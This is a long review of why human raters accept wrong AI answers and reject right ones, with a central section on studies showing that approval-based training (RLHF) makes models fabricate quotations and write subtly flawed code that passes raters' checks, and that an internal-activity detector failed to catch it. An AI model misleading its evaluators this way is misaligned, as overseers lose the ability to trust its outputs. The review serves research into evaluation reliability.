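These participants gave probabilities, so the experiment does not provide a false positive rate. But if length raises confidence in both correct and incorrect answers, it makes raters more lenient overall, as a lower criterion for accepting answers would.

Confident wording is misleading when it is unrelated to how likely the answer is to be correct. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' usual explanations led participants to overestimate the models' accuracy. When the researchers matched the wording to the probability the model assigned to its answer, participants' estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a 2025 UC Irvine release about the version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Steyvers calls the underlying problem "a disconnect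 between what LLMs know and what people think they know".

The second experiment, in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied the tone. Five language models wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, sometimes with a hidden instruction about style. The instruction told the model to be cautious and uncertain, to be authoritative and persuasive, to use simple language, or to use complex language. Crowd workers, who were asked to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked whether each response contained a factual error. The researchers carefully marked a sample of 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rates.

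| Hidden instruction | Responses in which crowd workers marked a factual error | Responses in which the researchers marked one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowd workers marked the fewest errors in the authoritative responses, although the researchers found about twice as many errors in them as in the cautious ones. Even if every error the workers marked there was real, they caught only 2.2 of every 24.6, so their false positive rate (the share of errors they missed) was at least 91%. For the cautious responses, the same calculation gives at least 43%.

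These percentages are approximate because the researchers marked only about 60 responses for each instruction, and they acknowledge that their marks are not strictly unbiased. The instructions also changed the length of the responses, not just the tone. Cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. That helps to explain why the researchers found fewer errors in them, but not why the crowd workers found more.

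Raters seem to trust a persuasive tone more than complex language. The crowd workers marked factual errors at about the same rate whether the language was simple or complex, although the researchers found somewhat fewer errors in the complex responses.

The authoritative tone also affected how often crowd workers noticed repetition, which anyone can spot without research. The researchers marked 10.5% of the authoritative responses as repetitive, while the crowd workers marked only 1.2%. The tone therefore cannot work only by discouraging people from looking things up. Perhaps raters form an overall impression of a response and let it influence how they judge the details. An earlier test in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* supports this explanation. The researchers showed some responses beside a prompt they had not been written for, and crowd workers marked more factual errors in them,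 despite instructions to ignore the prompt when judging factual accuracy. A bad impression made these raters harsher, so a good one could plausibly make raters more lenient.

Other findings are consistent with this but do not show causation. In the same study, responses that sounded more assertive got higher ratings for overall quality (a correlation of 0.68), but good responses may sound more assertive because they are good. Length is less consistently related to ratings. Crowd workers preferred longer responses until repetition became a problem, and they marked more factual errors in both very short and very long ones.

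Kabir and colleagues asked their participants why they had missed errors. Seven of the 12 said that ChatGPT's logical, comprehensive and easy-to-read explanations had made them believe the answer, and two mentioned how well it imitated a human. Their reasons are plausible, because in a separate comparison of 2,000 pairs of answers, ChatGPT used more confident language than human answerers did, including phrases like "this will certainly fix it". But the participants did not see the same wrong answers in a plainer style, and people do not always know what influenced their judgement.

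Oliveira and colleagues saw the same tendency in their evaluators, who often wanted more detail than the question asked for and seldom complained about irrelevant material. One evaluator criticised an answer as too brief even though the analysts considered it clear and complete. Answers to a question about bus passengers' rights ranged from 386 to 1,551 words, and the analysts did not find the longest one better in proportion to its length. These are observations of three people, without error rates, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

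### Missing an error that takes knowledge to see

Only someone who knows a particular fact can recognize some errors. Oliveira and colleagues tested this by asking chatbots about things that did not exist. Gemini, Google's chatbot, described a summit on AI and democracy that had supposedly taken place in Brussels in April 2025, and cited credible documents on topics such a summit might have covered. A rater who opened those documents would have found real pages on the right subject, and would have had to notice that none of them mentioned the summit to catch the error.

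Another question was about changes to a UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly stated that no such charter existed, then listed changes anyway. None of the three evaluators reported the problem, even though they worked on communication technology and knew the purpose of the study.

Lack of knowledge makes a rater less able to tell right from wrong, which alone should lead to both kinds of error. It is more likely to make a rater accept a wrong answer when the answer is well written and nothing in it prompts a closer look. In the study by Kabir and colleagues, six of the 12 programmers blamed their lack of expertise for the errors they had missed. The study found no significant link between missed errors and topic expertise, but with so few participants it could have detected only a very strong one.

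### Stopping when time runs out

Participants in that study used all 20 minutes they were given and got through five questions on average. They spent about two minutes on each answer, including the time to read the question and fill in the ratings.

Wen and colleagues set a tighter limit for a harder reading task. Their raters had three minutes, and used all of it, to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,800 words. Reading the whole passage at an ordinary 240 words a minute would take about 16 minutes. The raters could therefore read only about a fifth of it, and would have had to rely on a search or on the model's own account of the passage.

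Neither study compared different time limits, so we cannot tell how many of the false positives more time would have prevented. Running out of time also does not force a rater to accept an answer. Raters in Wen and colleagues' study could say they were not sure, which the researchers did not count as an acceptance.

### How training on approval makes wrong answers harder to catch

The wrong answers discussed so far were whatever a model happened to produce. However, developers often train models on people's ratings, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the first model to produce outputs with higher predicted ratings. Wen and colleagues tested whether this training makes wrong answers more convincing.

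The question-answering task used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, with the four answer options cut to the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose an option and argue for it. The programming task used APPS, the benchmark with 34 tests per problem. The models were seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek Coder.

The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways. One used a task-specific reward, based on human judgements of answers and arguments made without a time limit. The other used a general reward, based on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the outputs of two models. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for programming, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests, because raters did something similar in the pilot study.

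The raters for question answering were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The raters for programming were ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The researchers had started with 45 people for question answering and 20 for programming, and after a trial round they dropped those who were careless, inaccurate or inclined to agree blindly with the model. Unselected raters would probably have higher false positive rates. The programming interface prevented raters from copying the code into ChatGPT, which would have added errors caused by relying too much on an AI assistant.

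Raters gave their confidence that the model was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Only confidence above 50% counted as acceptance, so a rater who chose 50% ("not sure") counted as disagreeing with the model.

The pay scheme used by Wen and colleagues may have raised the false positive rate somewhat, both before and after training, by pushing undecided raters to commit themselves. It paid the same for correct acceptances and correct rejections. On question-answering items, a correct verdict paid $3 and an incorrect one $1.50. For programming, the pay also depended on confidence. A correct verdict paid $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75%, an incorrect one paid $1 at full confidence and $2 at 75%, and "not sure" paid $2. A rater with no idea whether a program was correct could therefore expect $5 on average for claiming full confidence, $3 for claiming 75% and only $2 for answering "not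 sure". Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "not sure", and they warn against treating the confidence ratings as true probabilities.

Raters did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training, and nobody judged the same question twice.

| Task and reward | False positive rate before | False positive rate after | Share of all verdicts wrong before | Share of all verdicts wrong after | Change in acceptances |
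|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Question answering, general | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% | +14.3 points |

Training made the models barely more accurate, but raters' false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted, rose by 18 to 24 percentage points. A developer who looked only at acceptances would have thought that the programming model had improved by 14 points. After a model was trained with the task-specific reward, raters judged its answers less accurately than a coin toss would have.

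Harder questions cannot explain the rise, because each pair of false positive rates covers only the 100 or so questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The raters also don't seem to have stopped trying. They used all three minutes on question answering with both versions of the model, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained version (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates went up for 71% of the raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% on programming. The statistical evidence is weakest for programming (p = 0.049, against 0.003 for each of the other two), which had only ten raters.

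The raters got worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones (discrimination, in signal detection terms). If they had only become more lenient (a lower criterion), they would have accepted more correct answers as well. The main results do not include a false negative rate, but we can roughly estimate the change in accepted correct answers from the acceptance and error rates, assuming the number of correct answers stays the same. Each extra wrong answer accepted adds one acceptance and one error, while each extra correct answer accepted adds one acceptance and removes one error. On programming, acceptances rose by 14.3 points and errors by 14.4, so practically all the extra acceptances were of wrong programs. With the task-specific reward, acceptances rose by 6.0 points and errors by 15.6, so accepted wrong answers must have risen by about 11 points, as a share of all answers, and accepted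 correct answers must have fallen by about 5.

### Why approval favours this error

RLHF can raise the false positive rate because an answer that raters accept earns the same reward whether it is right or wrong. In the earlier four-cell example, the raters reject 70 correct answers and 210 incorrect ones, so three-quarters of the reward the model could still gain is on questions it gets wrong. To gain that reward, the model must either learn to answer those questions correctly, which may be beyond its ability, or give wrong answers that raters accept.

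Training can lead raters to accept a larger share of wrong answers without the model intending to deceive anyone. In the previous section's example, raters accepted 20% of clumsy wrong answers and 50% of polished ones. If a model gives equal numbers of each, the false positive rate is 35%. Polished answers earn more reward, so training makes them more common. Once all the wrong answers are polished, the false positive rate is 50%, even though the raters have not changed and the model has no more knowledge than before. Wen and colleagues call the result "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended".

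With the task-specific reward, the same training apparently did not reduce false negatives. This is unexpected, because a correct answer that raters reject gets no reward.

To find out whether the flawed reward was responsible, the researchers also trained models that earned a reward only for being correct. They tested these on 160 of the original 250 questions. The models became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had under the flawed rewards. This is good evidence that the problem comes from rewarding approval and is not a side effect of the training method. (The question-answering model's explanations were unconvincing after this training, since nothing had rewarded it for explaining well, and raters often chose "not sure".)

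The raters' comments give some idea of how the trained models misled them. Before training, the question-answering model often contradicted itself, for example by arguing first for one option and then for the other. After training, it argued more consistently and made up better evidence. In one case, it argued for a wrong answer about the finances of open-access journals by inventing quotations full of statistics, and a rater cited those statistics as a reason to agree.

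Training made the model's incorrect programs more likely to pass the raters' quick checks. Raters often looked first for lines that would crash on unusual inputs, and the trained model wrote fewer of these. Its incorrect programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, which made them harder to follow. Raters then relied more on their own three to five simple tests, and the trained model's incorrect programs could pass all of them. Incorrect programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test. All of the mechanisms discussed so far probably contributed, but training changed many features of the answers at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each mattered.

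### How far the result reaches

The programming result is the least surprising of the three. The researchers designed the reward to imitate raters who rely on a few simple tests, so the model learned to pass simple tests, and raters who wrote such tests accepted its programs. The result shows what can happen when a reward misses the same errors as the raters, but this reward did not come from human feedback. The general reward for question answering is closer to ordinary practice because it used preferences from a public website, and it led to the highest false positive rate.

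The question-answering experiment also has a possible weakness. The list of training data gives the question and answer options as the model's input but does not mention the passage, and neither does the entry for the task-specific reward model. If the list is complete, neither model could check an argument against the text. Training could then reward an argument only for how convincing it sounded, and the language model could hardly have avoided inventing its evidence. However, the researchers also describe arguments that picked out fragments of the passage, which suggests that the model may have seen some of it. The effect could be smaller for a system that can read the source and is rewarded for quoting it accurately.

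Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two kinds of task and did not compare more and less capable raters. They also asked raters only whether an output was correct, and raters who give more detailed feedback might be harder to mislead. Their false positive rates date from 2024 and come from small models, so they are not estimates for current systems. The reason for the increase does not depend on model size, though. A more capable model would give fewer wrong answers, but those answers might be more convincing.

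*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* had already found a hint of this effect. Among responses that raters considered equally good, those from Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than those from Command, a Cohere model trained on preference scores by a different method. The paper calls this evidence preliminary because the two models also differ in other ways.

More recently, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* applies the idea to invented citations and describes Wen and colleagues' study as the closest earlier result. It also draws on their attempt to catch misleading programs with a detector that reads a model's internal activity. Such detectors had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but Wen and colleagues' detector did little better than chance on the model trained to win approval.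 The plan for the later study was therefore not to treat a failure of its own detector as evidence that the model has no internal sign of fabrication.

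## Why do raters reject right answers?

Raters reject a right answer when they think they have found something wrong with it or can't confirm that it is right. They may have a different, wrong answer in mind. The answer may look different from the reference, or the reference may be wrong. Some raters also demand more than the task required.

Researchers have studied this error less than wrong acceptance, and the QED raters made it far less often. Much of the evidence in this section therefore comes from related work, in which people answered questions instead of grading answers, or a computer did the grading.

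### Trusting their own wrong answer

Raters who work out their own answer naturally compare it with the one they are grading. If theirs is wrong, a correct answer looks like a mistake.

GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice biology, physics and chemistry questions, gives some idea of how often this could happen to experts. Experts wrote the questions, and other experts in the same field tried to answer them, for an average of almost $100 an hour. These validators chose the writer's option 65% of the time. The GPQA team read their responses and found that in a quarter of the disagreements, the validator had explicitly admitted or described making a mistake. One validator wrote about a quantum computing question, "I made a careless mistake, indeed," and added that a solver could have found the right option by elimination.

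The validators were not grading, but we can use their mistakes to estimate how often they would have rejected right answers. In every 100 attempts, validators agreed with the writer 65 times and admitted a mistake about 9 times (a quarter of the other 35). Suppose the writer was right in all 74 of those cases. Validators who graded the writer's answers by comparing them with their own would have rejected 9 of the 74, a false negative rate of 12%. The true rate could be higher, because people don't notice or admit all their mistakes, or lower, because seeing the right answer might have made some validators check their work.

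Experts who disagree with an answer key may also think less of the question. In *Savaal*, Noorbakhsh, Chandler and colleagues (2025) asked 76 experts to rate multiple-choice questions that a language model had written about the experts' own papers and dissertations. Before rating each question, the expert chose an option and then saw which one the system took to be correct. The experts chose the system's option on 1,411 questions and a different one on 109. They rated those 109 questions lower for clarity, quality of the options and usability in a quiz, but about the same for depth of understanding.

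Noorbakhsh and colleagues call this a bias, which may be partly right, but a bad question could also cause both the "wrong" choice and the low rating. If two options are defensible, an expert might pick the one the system hadn't marked as correct and rightly complain about the options. Some of the 109 may be the system's errors, since nobody else decided which option was correct. The experts also rated questions, not answers, so the study doesn't measure how often they would have rejected a right answer.

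### Expecting the answer to match the reference

A reference answer helps raters who don't know the subject, but it also gives them a new reason to reject correct answers. Exact matching, which accepts a response only if it is identical to the reference, is an extreme case of this problem. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) compared exact matching with people who saw the question, the reference and the response. The people accepted 961 of 1,200 responses, and exact matching rejected 78% of those. It accepted only one of the 239 responses that the people had rejected. Exact matching rejected many of the correct responses because they used different words from the reference or gave a different amount of detail. Others were correct answers that the reference did not include.

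People can see that two phrases mean the same thing, but they don't always agree on how close the meanings have to be. For *PEDANTS*, Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) hired native English speakers to judge short answers that did not exactly match the reference, using written rules adapted from trivia competitions. The rules allow well-known aliases and extra detail that contradicts nothing, but numbers and dates must be exact unless the question asks for an approximation. Even with these rules, pairs of annotators gave opposite verdicts on 801 of 6,626 answers, or 12.1%.

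If each answer has only one right verdict, one annotator was wrong in each of the 801 disagreements, so at least 6% of the 13,252 verdicts were errors. There were more if both annotators sometimes made the same mistake. We can't tell how many of these errors were wrong rejections. Haste may have contributed, because Li and colleagues expected annotators to judge 300 answers an hour, or one every 12 seconds, and paid a bonus for each answer beyond that.

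Even the researchers sometimes applied their rules inconsistently. For a question about the Earth's primary source of energy, the reference answer is "solar radiation from sun". The researchers count "solar energy from sun" as correct in their list of worked examples, but as incorrect in the instructions they wrote for GPT-4 as an automatic grader. They also reject "18 feet" as an answer to how tall a giraffe can grow because the reference is a range of 16 to 20 feet, though a sensible rater could easily accept that answer.

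Rounding can also lead raters to reject correct answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) has a more flexible rule for mathematics and physics problems, under which annotators accept an answer that matches the reference "to the precision warranted by the problem". This keeps them from rejecting a correct answer over a harmless difference in the last digit. But annotators still have to decide how much precision a problem warrants, and they may disagree.

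The right amount of detail seems to depend on the question. For a test collection published in 2006, two researchers searched for documents that supported the known answers to 110 factual questions from TREC 2002. They found that assessors were more likely to want a month as well as a year for a recent event, such as the start of the First World War, while "6th century" might be enough for when Muhammad lived. Assessors also disagreed about whether a country was a precise enough location.

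The two researchers concluded that strict rules about detail would not help, because the verdicts would no longer match what real users need. This objection is fair if the aim is to learn whether users would be satisfied. Trivia competitions, however, need consistency, because contestants will complain if the judge accepts a surname from one player and rejects it from another. Consistency probably matters more when comparing language models than it does for a single user, but a consistent rule can still be too strict.

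Some researchers warn their raters not to rely too much on the reference answer. Philipp and colleagues told their physicians that it was context, not a grading key. In *ANTIQUE* (2019), a related study, crowd workers rated how well forum answers addressed a question. The study labelled its reference a "possibly correct answer" and explained that a different answer could still be correct.

### When the reference or the question is at fault

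Raters who follow a reference faithfully will reject correct answers if the reference is wrong or incomplete. This sometimes happens on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. One contestant named Uranus as the third-largest planet in the solar system, and the show rejected the answer because the reference was Neptune. A panel later overruled the decision because Uranus has the larger diameter, although Neptune has more mass. The show also rejected and later accepted "endoscope" when the reference was "laparoscope", a type of endoscope. Li and colleagues collected 504 difficult rulings like these, but they chose half correct answers and half incorrect ones, so the collection can't show which error judges make more often.

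Official answers can also be wrong outside trivia. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) had crowd workers answer questions from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset. The researchers examined 50 of the answers that counted as errors and found that in 8 of them the worker was right and the official answer was wrong, so raters who relied on the official answer would have rejected those 8 correct answers.

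Lists of supporting documents can be incomplete in the same way. Researchers who test a new system on old TREC questions sometimes accept an answer only if the system cites a document on NIST's list for that question. The 2006 collection has an average of about 17 supporting documents per question, while NIST's lists averaged 3.7. One document missing from NIST's lists plainly states that Mount Vesuvius buried Pompeii.

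To see how much this matters, they removed the documents that the best TREC 2002 system had contributed to the list and scored its citations again. The share of its documents that counted as supportive fell by 31 percentage points, and the system dropped from first place to third. NIST had never meant its list for this purpose. A computer did the scoring, but human raters would have reached the same result if they had accepted only documents on the list.

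Raters sometimes reject a right answer because the question is flawed. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026), six medical experts graded open-ended answers to exam questions, with the official answer as context. They could discard unclear or invalid questions, and discarded 167 of 1,200 items (14%). Without that option, they would have had to mark those answers correct or incorrect even though the question might not have had a single right answer.

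Gold labels can still be wrong after experts have checked the questions. GPQA estimates how many are wrong in its "diamond" set, the part that passed the strictest checks. The estimate starts from the full set, where validators disagreed with the question writer 35% of the time. The validators admitted to mistakes in a quarter of those cases. Even if every other disagreement came from a flawed question, at most about 26% of the full set would be flawed, and at least 74% would have an objectively correct answer.

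A question enters the diamond set only if both validators chose the writer's option, or if one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. This leaves no unexplained disagreement, but a validator can still choose the writer's option for the wrong reason. The team therefore puts the share of diamond questions with an objectively correct answer between 74%, the estimate for the unfiltered questions, and 100%. They suspect that validators seldom agree for the wrong reason, which would put the share near the top of the range, but they haven't measured how often this happens.

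A rough calculation supports their guess. Suppose that 26 of every 100 questions are flawed, and that a validator picks the writer's option on those questions only by luck, one time in four. Two validators would both pick it on one flawed question in 16, so fewer than two of the 26 would pass. For overall agreement to be 65%, validators must pick the writer's option on about 79% of the sound questions, and both would do so on about 46 of the 74. About 97% of the questions that pass because both validators picked the writer's option would then be sound.

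This assumes that the validators' errors are independent, and they may not be. If the writer and both validators share a misconception, they will agree on a wrong answer, and a rater who knows better and rejects it will be counted as wrongly rejecting a right answer. So 74% is a reasonable lower estimate but not a guaranteed minimum.

Raters who spot a real error in a question may also be tempted to reject its right answer. The quantum computing question in GPQA refers to the Kraus operators of a state, but another validator pointed out that only quantum channels have them. A physicist later found an error in a formula as well, but could still tell which option was correct.

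### Rejecting what they cannot confirm

Raters sometimes reject an answer because they can't confirm it, even though they find no fault with it. The crowd workers in the SAFE comparison did something similar with true facts that Wikipedia did not mention. Rejecting a correct answer for this reason is a false negative only if the rater was asked whether the answer is correct, rather than whether a particular source supports it.

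Raters may also disagree about what counts as confirmation. For the 2006 test collection, two assessors independently judged 860 documents and agreed on 84% of them. Of their 138 disagreements, 80 were about whether a document that discussed the right answer in the right context supported it. Only 18 were cases where one assessor called a document supportive and the other called it irrelevant.

One question asked what year Alaska was purchased, and the known answer was 1867. According to one document, the US Secretary of State reached an agreement that year to purchase the territory from Russia. Most readers would probably take that as confirmation, but a strict assessor could object that the purchase itself might have come later. Another document says the United States took formal possession of Alaska in 1867, but doesn't mention a purchase.

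Whether a document confirms an answer can also depend on what the assessor already knows. Some articles described the basketball player Allen Iverson as a Hoya. Sports fans know this means he went to Georgetown University, but other people could not have worked that out from the text. The assessors' verdicts on these documents varied greatly. This evidence is indirect because they were judging documents rather than answers, but raters who had only such an article to go on and didn't know what a Hoya was might well reject "Georgetown" as unconfirmed.

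A rating form can turn doubt into a rejection. For *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018), annotators judged answers to search questions using paragraphs from a dataset. Some were confused when they had to call a response either correct or incorrect, so the researchers first asked whether the question made sense and the response was plausible, and then which paragraphs justified the response. This makes it possible to distinguish a plausible but unsupported answer from one that makes no sense. Wen and colleagues' "not sure" option also turned doubt into a rejection, whereas Philipp and colleagues let their physicians abstain.

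Some grading rules deliberately make rejection the default. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, annotators had to mark a response incorrect if it gave no definitive answer, for example because the model refused or claimed not to know. This rule is sensible for questions with a known answer, but it would also reject "nobody knows" when that is the best available answer.

### Asking more than the task requires

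Raters may believe an answer is right and still reject it because it is incomplete, badly supported or carelessly written. Whether this is an error depends on what the task was meant to measure.

For example, one TREC 2002 question asked which disciple received 30 pieces of silver for betraying Jesus. The builders of the 2006 collection wondered whether a supporting document had to mention the silver, or only that Judas betrayed Jesus. An assessor is right to insist on the silver if it is there to distinguish one disciple from another, but if it only describes a well-known event, insisting on it means rejecting good evidence.

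Mistakes in the reasoning can also lead raters to reject a right answer. A model may make a false claim halfway through a physics problem, correct it later and end with the right number. Raters who can give only one verdict might reject the whole solution. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* had annotators judge the final answer separately from the reasoning, so they could record that the answer was right and still mark the error.

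A separate question also makes missing information easier to handle. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023) asked crowd workers to rate how complete an answer was and, separately, whether its information was faithful to the source document. A worker could therefore mark an answer as missing major information without calling it incorrect.

The Polish medical study shows how hard it can be to decide whether raters are too strict. The experts accepted 220 of 743 answers, while a language model grader accepted 270. A senior physician reviewed 74 of the disagreements and found that some answers contained misspelled or non-existent medical terms, or added unnecessary material that contained an error. Others gave less detail than the official answer, or responded to a valid but unintended reading of the question.

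According to Lasik and colleagues, the experts tended to focus on clinical and linguistic errors, while the model relied more on overlap with the official answer. Rejecting an answer for its spelling is a false negative if the exam is meant to test medical knowledge alone, but spelling may matter a great deal if the answer might go into a patient's notes. The study can't show which experts, if any, were too strict, because it used their verdicts as the standard for the model.

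### How the causes differ from those of wrong acceptance

Raters reject a right answer either because a mistaken standard makes them see a flaw that isn't there, or because they lack the confirmation they want. When they accept a wrong answer, they have usually missed a flaw. Good writing can help to hide it, since people tend to judge information more favourably when it is easy to process (*ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, 2024).

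More checking should reduce wrong acceptances, but it may not prevent some wrong rejections. Raters who compare a correct answer with an incorrect reference answer will reject the correct one however carefully they read.

Language models that grade answers show a similar contrast. *SLMJury* (2026) found that 60–65% of the mistakes made by its three best model graders were wrong acceptances, which it links to a tendency to accept by default. Some of the correct answers they rejected were competition mathematics solutions with uncommon notation or an unusual derivation. Human raters may not behave the same way, but an unfamiliar method could plausibly lead them to reject correct answers too.

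The contrast does not hold when raters lack knowledge, because the same gap can lead to either error. Suppose a rater can't judge a fifth of the correct answers and a fifth of the incorrect ones, but judges the rest perfectly. If they reject everything they can't judge, their false negative rate is 20% and their false positive rate is zero. If they accept it all, the rates are reversed. The QED raters, who leaned heavily towards "correct", evidently did not reject everything they were unsure of.

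A false belief can make a rater both reject a right answer and accept a wrong one. Suppose raters believe a wrong option is correct on 12% of four-option questions, and grade every option by comparing it with their own choice. On each of those questions, they reject the correct option and accept one of the three incorrect ones. Their false negative rate is 12%, but their false positive rate is only 4%, because most wrong options don't match their mistake. If the answers come from a model that shares their misconceptions, the false positive rate could also reach 12%.

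A wrong reference answer has much the same effect. For *ClinicalBench* (2026), a physician checked an automatic grader that looked for keywords in answers about patients' records. The grader had wrongly rejected 97 answers and wrongly accepted 13. Errors in the reference answers accounted for 63% of the wrong rejections (about 61) and 85% of the wrong acceptances (about 11). We would expect more wrong rejections if correct answers rarely match a wrong reference and only a few incorrect answers do.

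The keyword method also caused both wrong rejections and wrong acceptances. It rejected all of one system's answers about family history, although the physician considered about 90% of them acceptable on a lenient reading. It accepted all of another system's answers about changes in a patient's treatment because they named the right drugs. The physician, who also checked whether the comparison was right, accepted fewer than half of these answers even on the lenient reading.

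In signal detection terms, wrong beliefs and wrong references reduce discrimination, because they make some correct answers look wrong and some incorrect answers look right. Rejecting by default makes the criterion stricter instead. If raters do this mainly when a question seems hard, their criterion will be stricter on hard questions than on easy ones.

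## How does perceived difficulty relate to each error?

When a question is hard, raters are probably worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If nothing else changed, they would make more errors of both kinds. But they may also become stricter or more lenient, which can cancel the increase in one error and add to the increase in the other.

We found no study that directly measured how perceived difficulty relates to wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, although one may exist. Such a study would ask people to grade answers from models or forums and to rate each question for difficulty, familiarity and interest, with gold labels from someone else. Sameki, Barua and Paritosh collected 50,000 judgements about the properties of 500 question–answer pairs from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, but these judgements can reveal errors only if someone also establishes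 which answers are correct. In Philipp and colleagues' study, physicians rated difficulty and graded answers, but the gold label was the physicians' own majority verdict, so a mistake that most of them shared would not show up as an error. We therefore have to infer the relationship from related tasks, such as exam grading, answering questions and grading by language models.

### Three meanings of "difficult"

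A question can be difficult in three senses. Its failure rate is the share of people who get it wrong, its perceived difficulty is how hard it seems to a particular rater, and its checking effort is how much work it takes to decide whether a given answer is right. These often go together, but not always.

Most people would fail to find the largest prime factor of 8,633 without a calculator, but a rater can reject the answer "96" at a glance because it is even. Rejecting "89" takes longer because 89 is prime and divides 8,633, so the rater has to do the division and notice that the other factor, 97, is larger. The effort of checking depends on the answer as well as the question, so a rater who reports only how hard the question is may leave out what matters most for grading.

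How often people get a question wrong depends on conditions such as time pressure. *QuALITY* (2021), the set of questions about long passages that Wen and colleagues later used, counts a question as hard if most people got it wrong under time pressure, which was true of about half of the questions. When other people answered without time pressure, the majority answer was right for 89.1% of the hard questions and 97.0% of the easy ones. Much of the difficulty seems to have been the time it took to find the answer in the passage.

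Perceived difficulty can depend on what came before. The Learning Scientists' *How Does Question Difficulty Order Affect Evaluations of Test Performance?* describes an experiment by Weinstein and Roediger in which students answered the same test questions in different orders. Those who saw the hard questions first were more pessimistic about how they had done. Psychonomic Society's *I know this guy. But wait, what was his name?* summarises a related finding by Pansky and Goldsmith that people's confidence in an answer on a general knowledge test seemed to depend on how easily it came to mind compared with their earlier answers. Both experiments were about people's judgements of their own answers, but a rater who calls a question hard might similarly mean that it was harder than the last few.

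Checking effort is easier to measure. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023) timed annotators as they decided whether a text was consistent with its source data. They then rated their confidence and the ease of the decision on separate scales. These ratings are useful because a quick verdict could mean that the text was easy to check or that the annotator did not check it properly.

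Effort is hard to estimate from the text or from disagreement among raters. *Analyzing Privacy Policies Using Contextual Integrity Annotations* (2018) found no strong correlation between the accuracy of crowd workers' majority labels and the length or readability of the excerpt, though all the correlations were below 0.5, which leaves room for a moderate one. *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (2019) counted a sentence from a medical text as difficult if crowd workers' labels differed from an expert's or, in the training data, from a predictive model's. In the training data, this measure had a correlation of only 0.30 to 0.34 with agreement among the workers.

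### How one error can rise without the other

The example rater from earlier sections has a d′ (ability to tell right answers from wrong ones) of 1.81 and a criterion c of −0.38, which is lenient. We can work out both error rates from these two values. The average conviction for correct answers is d′ above the average for wrong ones, and c is the distance of the rater's threshold from the midpoint between the averages, so:

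acceptance rate of correct answers = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false positive rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Φ reverses the z function: Φ(x) is the proportion of the standard bell curve's area to the left of x.

Now suppose hard questions reduce the rater's d′ to 1.0. If c stays at −0.38, the rater accepts Φ(0.88), or 81%, of correct answers and Φ(−0.12), or 45%, of wrong ones. Both errors are now more common. The table compares this with what happens if c also changes.

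| Questions | d′ | c | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.81 | −0.38 | 10% | 30% |
| Hard, same criterion | 1.0 | −0.38 | 19% | 45% |
| Hard, somewhat stricter | 1.0 | +0.02 | 32% | 30% |
| Hard, stricter still | 1.0 | +0.20 | 38% | 24% |
| Hard, more lenient | 1.0 | −0.78 | 10% | 61% |

With a criterion of +0.20, the rater accepts fewer wrong answers to hard questions than to easy ones. But the rater is also worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones when the questions are hard, and rejects 38% of the correct answers to them. The false positive rate alone could therefore make the rater seem more careful on hard questions.

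Raters can show these changes in c even if they always use the same threshold for accepting an answer. On some hard questions, perhaps those with a counterintuitive result in probability, the correct answer may look less convincing than usual while the wrong answers look no different. The false positive rate would then stay at 30% and the false negative rate would rise to 32%. On other hard questions, the correct answer may look as convincing as usual, but only a specialist could see what is wrong with the incorrect ones. The false negative rate would then stay at 10% and the false positive rate would rise to 61%.

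Difficulty may therefore not always increase the same error. Which error it increases could depend on whether the questions are hard because the right answers look odd or because the wrong answers look good.

### When a tendency to accept looks like difficulty

A question's failure rate can also reflect people's tendency to favour one answer. *An Audit of Measurement Quality and Answer Bias* (2026) examined true/false questions from classroom polls. Among students who had answered at least ten, 77% leaned towards "True". On average, 76.9% of responses were right when the statement was true, but 64.0% when it was false.

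We can treat each statement as an answer for the students to grade. They wrongly accepted about 36% of the false statements and wrongly rejected about 23% of the true ones. This gives a d′ of roughly 1.1 and a c of roughly −0.19, so the students were mildly lenient. This leniency at least partly explains why they misjudged a larger share of the false statements, which need not have been about harder material.

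The same problem would arise if researchers measured how hard an answer is to grade by the share of raters who misjudge it. If the raters are lenient, most of the "difficult" answers will be wrong ones. In the QED study, even the wrong answers that raters caught most often were harder to judge than most of the correct ones. It would be circular to explain the raters' acceptance of those wrong answers by their difficulty if the only evidence of difficulty is that raters accepted them.

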